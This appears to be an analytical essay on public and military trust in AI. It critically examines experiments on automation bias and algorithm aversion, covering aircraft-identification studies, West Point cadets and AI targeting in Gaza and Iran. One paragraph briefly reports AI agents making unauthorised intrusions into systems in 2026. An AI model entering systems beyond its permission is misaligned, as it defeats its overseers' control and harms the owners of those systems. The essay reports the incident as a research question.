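In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung used examples from government services to test how people respond to an algorithm's failure. They found that people who learn of one algorithm's failure expect another algorithm to fail too, and that people generalize less from one person's failure to another person. They suggest this is because people see AI systems as more alike than human beings. The experiments did not involve weapons, but the explanation is not specific to government services.

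Similarly, Ross (2008) found in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* that when people worked with two aids at once, the reliability of one affected how much they trusted the other. Trust spreads as well as distrust. Duan and colleagues found that users carried their trust in one AI system over to the next. People's expectations of an unknown machine may therefore depend on whether they last heard about a success or a failure.

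Whether it is reasonable to generalise from one machine's failure to another depends on what the machines have in common. Two copies of the same program, unlike two clerks, share every fault. The 737 MAX crashes are also relevant to automated launch, because the flight-control software acted on wrong data from a faulty sensor and a launch computer would depend on sensors too. A chatbot's invented facts seem less relevant to a launch system that follows fixed rules.

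Surveys about self-driving cars offer a test outside the laboratory. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and within days a Tesla driver died in California while using Autopilot. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of American drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, and was still 71 per cent in early 2019. This is consistent with publicised failures causing lasting distrust, but the share had also fallen by 15 points during 2017, from 78 per cent, without a comparable event. The surveys also asked about fear of riding, and a person can be afraid of a car that she thinks is safer than most drivers.

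Kahn and colleagues observe that people often blame the software when cars with self-driving features crash, even though driver misuse has contributed to many accidents. This could make people distrust the technology more than its faults justify. For example, if a driver ignores repeated alerts and the public hears only that "the self-driving car crashed", people may blame the technology for the driver's mistake.

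There is little evidence on more recent failures, and no survey seems to have measured public trust before and after the unauthorised intrusions by AI agents that companies disclosed in summer 2026. The intrusions would make an interesting test because the agents' fault was entering systems without permission, rather than failing at what they were trying to do. Someone who read about this might think AI both more capable and less controllable, so a single question about "trust in AI" could miss both changes. A useful survey would ask separately how accurate people think such systems are and how likely they think the systems are to stay within their orders.

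### Unfamiliar technology and killer robots in films

The effect of unfamiliarity is hard to isolate. Kahn and colleagues cite behavioural research that found a lack of technological knowledge led to fear and rejection, and other studies in which people with direct experience of self-driving cars were more likely to think them safe. But people who already like a technology are more likely to try it, so experience may be a result of trust as well as a cause. The initial optimism in the forecasting and soldier experiments also shows that people do not distrust every machine they have not used. Dzindolet and colleagues note that researchers writing in 1973 had found negative expectations of automation. Few people had used a computer then, so unfamiliarity with computers in general may have mattered more than it does now.

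Most people have seen armed robots only on screen. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used a survey experiment to examine whether such portrayals influence Americans' views of autonomous weapons. People who had watched more films about frightening, armed artificial intelligence were more opposed to these weapons. This fits the prediction that films cause distrust, but people who already worry about technology may choose films that reflect that worry. Frequent viewers of science fiction films may also differ from others in age, sex or politics.

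People can also oppose a machine without expecting it to fail, and the films show why. In *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine is built to go off if anyone attacks the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. A deranged American general orders an attack, one bomber gets through, and the machine goes off. By Schwartz and Horowitz's definition, this is not a mistake, because the machine acted only after an attack. The disaster happens because nobody can stop a machine that is working as designed. In *The Terminator*, the military computer is dangerous because it is extremely good at killing people.

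A viewer persuaded by these films might oppose automated launch and still think that computers read sensors accurately. If researchers ask only how likely a launch by mistake is, that viewer could give a low estimate, while another could give a high one because they take "mistake" to mean any launch that humans would regret. To find out whether films affect beliefs about reliability, researchers would need to ask separately about false alarms and about machines that nobody can switch off. They would also need to show the films to people chosen at random, instead of comparing people who happened to have seen them with people who had not.

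### The USS *Vincennes*

Dzindolet and colleagues expected soldiers in combat to underuse automation more often than overuse it, because people make more effort themselves when lives are at stake. They cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. They also describe the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an alarm that has been wrong before.

In the best-known military case, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They treat the crew's error as algorithm aversion.

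This was algorithm aversion only if the crew registered what the system was showing and preferred their own view. In their 2024 report, Kahn and colleagues give a somewhat different account, in which the crew did not seem to recognise the information at all. They conclude that people under extreme stress may misinterpret a system's output or fail to trust it appropriately. If the crew misread the display, their mistake may have had nothing to do with their opinion of the machine.

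Stress and expectation probably caused the misreading. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. The Navy's own investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress had probably played a significant part and that crew members had unconsciously distorted data to fit the attack they expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment". It is close to confirmation bias, which can distort how people interpret a human report as easily as how they interpret a screen.

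Had a human lookout reported the same altitude, a crew averse to algorithms should have believed him, while a crew convinced it was under attack might have misheard or dismissed him too. The captain did hear false reports from his own crew that the aircraft was descending, but nothing in these accounts suggests that he weighed those reports against the computer's and believed them because they came from people.

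Kahn and colleagues also use the incident to warn that people trained to be sceptical of a system can fail to trust it when they should. But the Navy training manual they quote dates from three years after the shootdown, so it may not describe what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. The case is strong evidence that accurate data do not prevent a disaster if nobody reads them correctly, but it is weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

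### When distrust is justified

Distrust of a new machine may be sound judgement. If a targeting system has passed 50 trials without an error, its true error rate could still be almost 6 per cent, because a system that errs that often has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 50. A commander whose analysts are wrong in 3 per cent of cases therefore has good reason to wait for more tests. The machine may turn out to be the better option, but she could not have known that from the evidence she had. She also loses little by waiting if the tests will be finished in a few months, whereas she cannot undo a strike on the wrong building.

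Dietvorst's participants had less excuse for distrusting the model. Those who saw only its forecasts could reasonably conclude that the task was harder than they had thought, although that should have lowered their confidence in themselves too. Those who also saw human forecasts could compare the two track records. Most of them saw the model do better, and many still chose the human forecaster.

Few judgements about military AI resemble that choice, because the public rarely sees test results. A person who expects an autonomous weapon to fail more often than a soldier could be right, and nobody can call her biased without knowing how often each fails. Refusing to change her mind after seeing good test results, or demanding proof that the machine is reliable but not that the soldier is, would be better evidence of bias.

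The second of these faults is a real possibility in the nuclear case. No computer has shown that it can decide correctly when to launch, but no national leader has much of a record in nuclear crises either. Still, people have controlled nuclear weapons for some eighty years and have never launched one because of a false alarm. That history is evidence for preferring a human leader, though it includes several near misses. But someone who simply assumes that a leader would stay calm and read the warning screens correctly is giving the human a benefit of the doubt that the computer does not get.

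## The case that knowledge and experience decide the direction

Some people trust machines too much and others too little, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that the difference depends largely on how much a person knows about AI. They expect people who know nothing about it to be sceptical, because unfamiliar technology can provoke fear. They expect people who know a little to trust it too much, because they feel that they understand it but don't know enough to see its limits, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as its performance justifies. If this is right, automation bias and algorithm aversion are both real but affect different people, and a public's attitude depends on how many of its members know nothing, a little or a lot.

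If the argument holds for nuclear weapons, the respondents in a single survey who know least about AI should be the most afraid that an automated arsenal will fire by mistake. Those who know a little should be the least afraid, and experts should fall in between. An average for the whole public would hide this pattern.

Horowitz and Kahn use "background" to mean a combination of knowledge of how AI works, familiarity from hearing or reading about it, and experience of using it. They predict that people with the least background will rely on a machine less than its accuracy justifies. Reliance should then rise with background and peak among people with a limited amount, who will rely on the machine too much. With more background, reliance should fall back towards the justified level and stay near it.

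### The comparison with the Dunning–Kruger effect

Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect. The psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger reported in 1999 that people who are bad at something tend to overrate their ability at it. The curve is closer to the "beginner's bubble", a later idea from Carmen Sanchez and Dunning, in which a little learning makes people overconfident and further learning reduces that overconfidence. This later idea allows for complete novices to be cautious.

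The comparison with the Dunning–Kruger effect is imperfect, because that effect is about confidence in oneself, while automation bias is about reliance on a machine. People who overrate themselves might well ignore the machine. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on the limits of the comparison, cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted.

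The two ideas are compatible if we distinguish skill at a task from knowledge of AI. Someone who overrates her ability to identify aircraft will ignore a computer that disagrees with her, but if she overrates her understanding of computers, she may follow it when she shouldn't. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation of their curve depends on this overconfidence about AI, but their analysis does not compare how well participants thought they understood AI with how well they actually understood it.

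Experience may also make people overconfident. Horowitz and Kahn draw on the "hype cycle", a model from the consulting firm Gartner in which expectations of a new technology rise too high, collapse and then recover. They suggest that people become overconfident again, though in a more stable way, once a technology is mature and familiar. This fits the evidence on pilots and missile crews, who stopped checking machines that had long worked well, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that experience leads to appropriate reliance. Experience probably helps when it teaches people how a machine fails, but it may do harm if they only see the machine succeed.

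### The nine-country aircraft experiment

Horowitz and Kahn tested their argument in 2022 with a survey experiment on about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults. They published the results in *International Studies Quarterly* in March 2024, and a preprint from June 2023 gives the design and figures in detail.

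Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They could tell by comparing three features with a guide: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden, and learned after each one whether their answer was right.

Ten real rounds followed, five easier and then five harder. Difficulty depended on the time limit, which was ten or seven seconds, and on how much of the aircraft was visible in the picture. In some of the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could be certain of the answer.

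After each answer, a "team member" usually offered a recommendation. The researchers randomly varied three things about it:

- The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained.
- The recommendation was either right or wrong.

These combinations make eight kinds of advice. Participants in a ninth condition received no advice, and their first answer was final. The others could change their answer after receiving advice, and the main outcome was whether they did.

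Participants switched answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. But the advice contradicted their answer only about half the time, because the researchers chose at random whether it was right. If participants switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in nearly half of those rounds.

They also had little reason to trust their own answers. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, and guessing between friend and enemy would average 2.5. The advice was no better than a guess, since about half of it was wrong however well tested the adviser was said to be. Participants did not know this, so a person who switched because an algorithm had passed extensive tests was acting sensibly on what the researchers had told her.

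### How much each factor changed people's answers

Switching after advice from the AI first rose and then fell as AI background increased. The same shape appeared when Horowitz and Kahn analysed each part of the background measure separately:

| Estimated chance of switching after AI advice | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
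| Experience of AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

A rise from 20 to 25 per cent means one extra switch in every 20 rounds. This is somewhat larger than the effect of difficulty. Harder rounds raised switching by 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and by 4.1 when it was a human. Describing the adviser as well tested raised switching by only 1.7 points for an AI and 1.6 for a human.

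Among well-tested advisers, people switched most often for the human, but among those still in training, they switched more often for the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst prone to human error. Dzindolet's students similarly had high expectations of an automated aid before they saw it fail.

People who did well in practice relied less on advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent of those who got all five right. The best performers also paid more attention to the AI's testing, switching about 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested algorithm and 16 per cent for one still in training, while the worst performers treated both alike. The exception was the well-tested human analyst, on whose advice people switched about 24 per cent of the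 time however well they had done in practice.

The results on trust are harder to interpret. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants' trust in AI from their agreement with seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting" and "I find artificial intelligence sinister." Participants with above-average trust switched substantially more often when the AI was well tested, while testing made little difference to those with below-average trust. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that more trusting people rely on AI more. But in their four statistical models of the knowledge curve, which hold other characteristics constant, a better opinion of AI goes with slightly less switching, and the effect is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only one. Unless the trust scale was reversed in those models, the experiment does not clearly show that trust increases reliance.

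None of these factors explains much about why a particular person switched in a particular round. On a standard measure of fit that runs from 0 (no explanatory power) towards 1, the models with AI background score about 0.01 or less. Such scores are common when researchers try to predict single yes-or-no choices, but it is an exaggeration to say that knowledge decides whether a person over-trusts or under-trusts when, at most, it affects the odds.

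### Who is at the top of the curve

The curve's most hopeful prediction, that well-informed people rely on AI appropriately, has the least evidence behind it. The background index ran from 0 to 1, with familiarity and experience each making up two-fifths and knowledge one-fifth. Horowitz and Kahn gave knowledge less weight because their two quiz questions were so difficult that only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both correctly.

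A participant could therefore score 0.8 without answering any quiz question correctly, by having heard about AI from several sources, knowing how to program, and recognising which everyday applications use AI. Such a person is an interested user who may not understand how a targeting algorithm fails. Few participants scored that high; the average was 0.23, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31.

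The equation for the curve reveals a further problem. If *b* is a person's AI background score, and other characteristics stay fixed, Horowitz and Kahn estimate:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching, so they rise and fall with the chance of switching. A curve of this form peaks where *b* = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. More than three-quarters of participants scored lower than that, so by this estimate they were on the upward slope, where knowing more about AI goes with following it more. In the simple averages, which don't adjust for other characteristics, the peak is at a much lower score, near the average.

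The equation starts at 20 per cent for a score of 0 and reaches the reported 16 per cent only at a score of 1. The highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the equation gives about 19 per cent, so the 16 per cent figure applies to no one who took part. An equation with a squared term also has to bend back down eventually, even if few people score high enough to confirm that it should. The downturn is not purely a product of the equation, because the simple averages fall too and then level out at higher scores, though only a small group scored that high.

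At those scores, the best-informed participants switched about as often as the least informed. Horowitz and Kahn interpret roughly the same rate as aversion in one group and appropriate reliance in the other. The rate alone cannot justify these different interpretations, because it does not distinguish switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones. Someone who switches 20 per cent of the time might be choosing well or at random.

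Some evidence suggests that participants who knew more about AI were better at deciding when to take its advice. Among participants who did badly in the practice rounds, Horowitz and Kahn measured how often switching on the AI's advice turned a wrong answer into a right one instead of the reverse. This share rose from around 50 per cent among those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Someone who was guessing at the aircraft and switched blindly would have been right about half the time, so 70 per cent suggests discernment. This result supports the theory better than the switching curve does, although it comes from the top of the scale, where there were few participants, and mainly from people who were poor at the task.

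### Familiarity and support for civilian and military uses

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) used two surveys of 1,000 American adults each, conducted around the 2018 and 2020 elections. Both asked how much people supported self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery, autonomous cyber defence and autonomous weapons, on a scale from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive).

The 2020 survey also gave each person an AI score from 0 to 5, based on whether they used AI at home or at work, whether they thought they used algorithms when choosing films or music, and how they did on two quiz questions. The researchers then estimated how support differed between people with low and high scores:

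| Use of AI | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 | Higher support among people with high AI scores, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 | 9% |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 | 10% |
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 | 6% |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 | No significant difference |

People who knew and used AI more were more supportive of every use except weapons. They were also more supportive of cyber defence, so the divide was not between civilian and military uses. Horowitz and colleagues argue that Americans feel familiar with armed AI from films and campaigns against "killer robots" but have no personal experience of it, whereas many expect to ride in a self-driving car or undergo surgery. If so, using AI for everyday tasks may not make people more comfortable with AI weapons.

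The exception for weapons is not clear-cut. When the researchers examined the parts of the AI score separately, they found that people who used AI at home or at work were also significantly more supportive of autonomous weapons. Using algorithms to choose films and music made no significant difference to support for weapons, and quiz performance did not predict support for any of the four technologies. Horowitz and colleagues suspect that the quiz questions were too hard, but the result may also mean that being used to a technology affects political support more than understanding it does.

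The paper's subtitle, *How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt*, refers to a second argument, that people resist handing over tasks they are used to doing themselves. If so, drivers should be warier of self-driving cars than people who are used to being driven. Among people who never used ride-sharing apps before the pandemic, 42 per cent supported autonomous vehicles, compared with more than 60 per cent of those who did. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, politics and AI score. But people who use ride-sharing apps may simply like new technology. There was no statistically significant difference between people with and without a driving licence, which is a better comparison. Nor was there one between support for autonomous vehicles and support for autonomous surgery, although few people could perform surgery themselves. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*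 (2025), a review of public attitudes, repeats the suggestion that familiarity with a task might reduce support for automating it, but the evidence in the original surveys is weak.

Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed a representative sample of 690 local officials in the United States. Officials who said they were more familiar with AI were more likely to approve of its use in facial recognition, natural disaster planning and military surveillance. Military surveillance does not involve a machine firing a weapon, so this result is consistent with the idea that familiarity has less effect on attitudes to lethal uses.

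These surveys show support rising with familiarity, with no sign of a later fall. They do not refute the curve, because only three of the 1,000 people in the 2020 survey reached the top AI score, and because supporting a policy is different from following a machine's advice. But they make it risky to use the curve to predict political opinion.

### Whether knowledge causes the difference

Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned the advice, but they could not do the same with participants' knowledge of AI. People who know about AI differ from others in many ways that could affect how they respond to advice. Horowitz and Kahn controlled for age, sex, education, political ideology, country and practice scores, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanations, but not others such as curiosity or attentiveness. For example, someone who rushes through a survey may claim to know nothing about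 AI and leave every first answer unchanged, and would then look averse to algorithms without having any opinion of them.

The experiment's data could allow a stricter test of whether knowledge of AI matters because it changes how people see AI. If it does, the curve should appear when the adviser is an algorithm and disappear when it is a human analyst. If the curve appears for both, it reflects willingness to take advice in general. The preprint reports the curve only for the AI adviser, so this question remains open. An even better test would randomly assign participants to learn nothing, a little or a lot about AI, and then compare the three groups.

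A more recent analysis by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gives the theory little support. They reused the aircraft task to compare West Point cadets with 702 young, university-educated participants from the nine-country sample, and examined who followed wrong advice from an AI in the easier rounds. AI background did not significantly predict who followed it (estimated effect 0.069, standard error 0.116). However, they tested only for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a tendency to follow the advice that rose and then fell as AI background increased.

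### Knowledge of AI since the spread of chatbots

When Horowitz and Kahn collected their data in 2022, few people had knowingly held a conversation with an AI. Experience with AI mostly meant programming or recognising that a familiar application used AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that the answers remain valid because the average person is still at an early stage of learning about AI. But within that early stage, their theory predicts that people who know nothing will be wary and people who know a little will be overconfident. If chatbots have moved millions of people from the first group to the second, the theory implies more over-reliance today than in 2022.

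Recent evidence suggests that using AI and knowing about it can have opposite effects on trust. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* (2025) reports a survey experiment on how much trust patients lose in health professionals who use AI to help with a diagnosis. The loss was smallest among people who used AI most often and largest among those who said they knew most about it. The researchers suggest that knowledgeable people are more aware of AI's limitations and risks. The analysis was exploratory, and people may overstate their knowledge. Still, the result is a reason not to combine use and knowledge in a single index, since a person who chats with an AI every day and a person who has studied its errors could get the same score but react in opposite ways.

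*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review of research on teaching people about AI, cites a study in which general digital skills increased trust in medical AI, while knowledge of AI in particular reduced it. The review also describes the relationship between familiarity and trust as consistently non-linear, which broadly agrees with Horowitz and Kahn. It concludes that education adjusts people's reliance on AI instead of simply raising their trust.

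*Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that a Danish index of AI literacy had risen to 0.56 by late 2025, while an index of trust in AI stayed at 0.41. This also counts against the idea that people will trust AI once they understand it. It neither supports nor refutes the curve, because some Danes could have moved towards over-trust while others moved past it, leaving the average unchanged.

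### From following advice to judging reliability

The curve measures how much participants relied on the algorithm, not how reliable they thought it was. Most participants in the aircraft experiment were close to guessing, so they had reason to give up their own answer for the algorithm's even if they thought the algorithm was mediocre. People who judge an autonomous weapon in a survey do not face that choice.

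Horowitz and Kahn's experiment gives a reason to expect beliefs and behaviour to diverge. People with more AI background trusted AI more on average, but those near the top of the scale followed its advice less often than those in the middle. The trust score also combines several opinions that need not go together. A survey cited in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* found that teachers who understood AI better saw both more benefits and more reasons for concern, which could cancel out in a single score.

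Only one of the seven statements in the trust score, that AI is "on balance, more accurate than humans", was about reliability. About 46 per cent of participants agreed with it, while 43 per cent thought AI dangerous and 36 per cent found it sinister. Many people in these nine countries therefore already had a favourable view of AI's accuracy, at least in general and before the spread of chatbots. The preprint does not break this answer down by AI background, although doing so would be the most direct test of whether knowledge shapes how reliable people expect a military machine to be.

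## Whether soldiers over-trust or refuse advice from targeting systems

Unlike most people in the nine-country aircraft experiment, soldiers and intelligence analysts have to identify real targets, and some now have software that recommends whom or what to attack. If they trust the software too much, a human "in the loop" offers little protection against its errors. If they refuse sound advice, they may kill people whom the software had correctly identified as civilians.

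### Human checks in Gaza and Iran

Israel's Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and people with high scores became potential targets. According to unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the list held as many as 37,000 names at one point. The officers said the army knew the system was right only 90 per cent of the time, yet they spent just seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the person was a man. Fortune (2024) reported these claims but could not verify them. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking their sex would have cleared few of them. The Israel Defense Forces replied that they direct strikes only at military targets and operatives. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin doubt that the checks were so hasty.

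Another Israeli system, Gospel, suggests sites to strike. IDF officials credited it with greatly increasing the number of targets in Gaza from about 50 a year, according to the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). Accounts of the human role differ. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes media claims that an analyst merely confirms each target before a commander decides. The IDF says it aims for a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's. RUSI doubts that even the IDF has a system as sophisticated and autonomous as the media reports imply. Mimran, an expert on military technology and law who has taken part in targeting deliberations, told SIGNAL Media that a team weighs the intelligence, the risks and the legality of an attack, and that commanders may disregard Gospel's recommendations.

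A complete match between the analyst's conclusion and Gospel's is a strong safeguard if the analyst studies the intelligence before seeing Gospel's answer. An analyst who sees the answer first may go along with it, much as Dzindolet's students did when they saw the aid's verdict before giving their own.

In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI, according to a Washington Post report cited by Georgia Tech (2026). They used the Maven Smart System together with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Georgia Tech explains that Maven picks out potential targets from satellite images and other intelligence, while Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work at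 once and planners may have chosen some of the targets before the war.

*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, links AI-accelerated targeting to a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike was still under investigation in September 2026, so it is not yet evidence of either over-trust or careful checking.

These accounts show that software has made more targets available, and faster, but not how often reviewers overruled it or should have. Researchers can measure both in experiments because they know which advice is wrong.

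### West Point cadets and young civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin saw reasons why soldiers might or might not over-rely on AI. Officers might do so because they have to decide quickly, know the limits of their own judgement, and often lack the technical knowledge to see a system's risks. But cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, learn about AI and military decision-making whatever their subject. They also have a strong incentive to learn to use such tools properly, because they may need them in combat.

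In May 2025 the researchers gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets. They compared the results with those of 702 people in the 2022 nine-country sample who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Young civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| AI background, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer after human advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |
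| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in training | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Civilians followed wrong AI advice more than twice as often as cadets did, in 9.0 per cent of all rounds counted compared with 3.9 per cent. These figures understate how readily both groups followed wrong advice, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. In a separate analysis of only the easier rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that civilians followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent. The two sets of figures are consistent because about half of the advice was wrong. The civilians' 143 errors are 9.0 per cent of 1,592 rounds, but 18.0 per cent of half that number.

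The gap remained after the researchers controlled for AI background, opinions of AI, practice scores, age and sex. None of these factors predicted who would follow wrong advice, but the West Point cadets had about 60 per cent lower odds of following it. The cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft doesn't seem to explain the result, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

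Cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, and hardly at all to whether it was an AI or a person. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training. For the civilians, neither difference was statistically significant. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated than civilians'. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had read about the advisers, but those descriptions could not help them tell right advice from wrong, because the well-tested advisers were wrong just as often as the others.

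The switching rates are best used to compare conditions, because the paper's summary statistics give overall rates about twice as high (23 per cent for civilians and 14 per cent for cadets). The contrast between the two groups is similar in both sets of figures.

The cadets' opinions show why a single trust score can mislead. They scored slightly higher than civilians on the seven-statement trust scale, 0.61 against 0.59, yet they relied on AI less. They were more likely to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it, and much less likely to call it sinister. But they were also more likely to think it dangerous, and they doubted its accuracy. Among civilians, agreement that AI is on balance more accurate than humans exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points, while among cadets disagreement exceeded agreement by 7 points.

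Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think military training probably helped the cadets make fewer errors than the civilians, though they accept that they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets took part three years later, after chatbots had spread. Only 45 per cent of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, and those who volunteered may have been more conscientious than the rest. Testing American civilians in the same month as the cadets, or testing cadets before and after their AI training, would help to separate these explanations.

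### What the aversion figures can show

The cadets seem as prone to algorithm aversion as the civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. They concluded that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

People who keep their first answer may distrust the machine or may simply feel sure of what they saw, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish the two. The best check is to compare responses to AI and human advice. Both groups switched slightly more often for the AI, so a dislike of algorithms does not seem to explain why participants kept their answers.

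Sticking to an answer can also be reasonable. Suppose a cadet is right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice, and believes that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, then when the two disagree:

chance that the AI is right = (0.80 × 0.23) ÷ (0.80 × 0.23 + 0.20 × 0.77) ≈ 0.54

The cadet has almost no reason to switch. For a civilian who is right 52 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.79, so he should usually accept the AI's advice. In practice, the AI's advice was no more accurate than a coin toss and less accurate than the typical cadet, so most cadets who refused it were not showing algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

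It is also unclear whether the researchers counted rejections as they describe. They say they kept only the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, that should leave about half of the easier rounds with AI advice. Four of the nine kinds of round involved an AI, and everyone played five easier rounds, so the 702 civilians should have had about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, and the 236 cadets about 524. The totals in the paper are 1,592 and 516, which are close to those numbers and about double what would remain if the researchers had removed the rounds in which the AI agreed.

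If the count still includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, a participant who was right and kept that answer would count as rejecting correct advice. That would explain the extraordinarily high rejection rate. About half of the advice was correct, so 718 rejections of correct advice in 1,592 rounds would mean that civilians rejected it 90 per cent of the time.

A rough correction shows how much this could matter. It assumes that exactly half of the advice was correct and that first answers were as accurate as in practice:

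| Easier rounds with AI advice | Young civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with correct advice | 796 | 258 |
| Counted as rejecting it | 718 | 229 |
| Estimated rounds in which the AI simply agreed | 414 | 199 |
| Remaining refusals | 304 | 30 |
| Refusals as a share of all rounds | 19% | 6% |

On these assumptions, cadets were less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice and also less likely to refuse correct advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin had predicted that cadets would show less aversion, but reported that the evidence went against this prediction.

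The correction is too rough to reverse the paper's finding. People may have been less accurate under time pressure than in practice, and the cadets' figure depends on very few rounds. The totals would also fit a count of contradicting advice across the easier and harder rounds combined, and then the high rate of refusal might be real. The paper's appendix does not settle the question. The claim that aversion was far more common than automation bias is much less secure than the result on wrong advice, which is fairly secure because keeping an answer the AI agrees with cannot count as following bad advice.

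### Strikes that would kill civilians

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied decisions about hypothetical strikes that, unlike the aircraft task, could kill people and required participants to weigh the lives of bystanders. They built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

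*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations. Participants in its experiments were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. This preference was strongest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage to civilians and their property. Shereshevsky ran the experiments because legal and ethical scholars often assume that people will rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations, and they repeat this so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence from war.

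This is better evidence of algorithm aversion than the West Point figures, because it compares a machine with a human adviser on the same kind of decision. It doesn't prove that the participants were mistaken, since preferring the officers was an error only if the software was at least as accurate as they were. People who had read about Lavender's reported errors had some reason to doubt that it was.

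This comparison, like any between a machine and a human, shows only which source people preferred. They may still have relied too much on both. To find automation bias in the strict sense, researchers need to include recommendations that participants could have recognised as wrong, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin did.

Shereshevsky explains that civilian casualties make people more wary of a machine because they are reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high. Participants may have thought the software more likely to misidentify a target in a crowded area. Or they may have thought it equally accurate but wanted a human to share responsibility for the deaths. Approval rates alone cannot distinguish this moral preference from a belief about reliability.

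The engineer Mary Cummings proposed an opposing theory about responsibility, called moral buffering, in which people rely on a machine for difficult decisions because it lets them feel less guilty if things go wrong. If this were the main influence, participants should have preferred the software most when the strike would kill many civilians, but that was when they preferred it least. Moral buffering might still affect people who carry out real strikes, since nobody feels guilty about deaths in a simulation.

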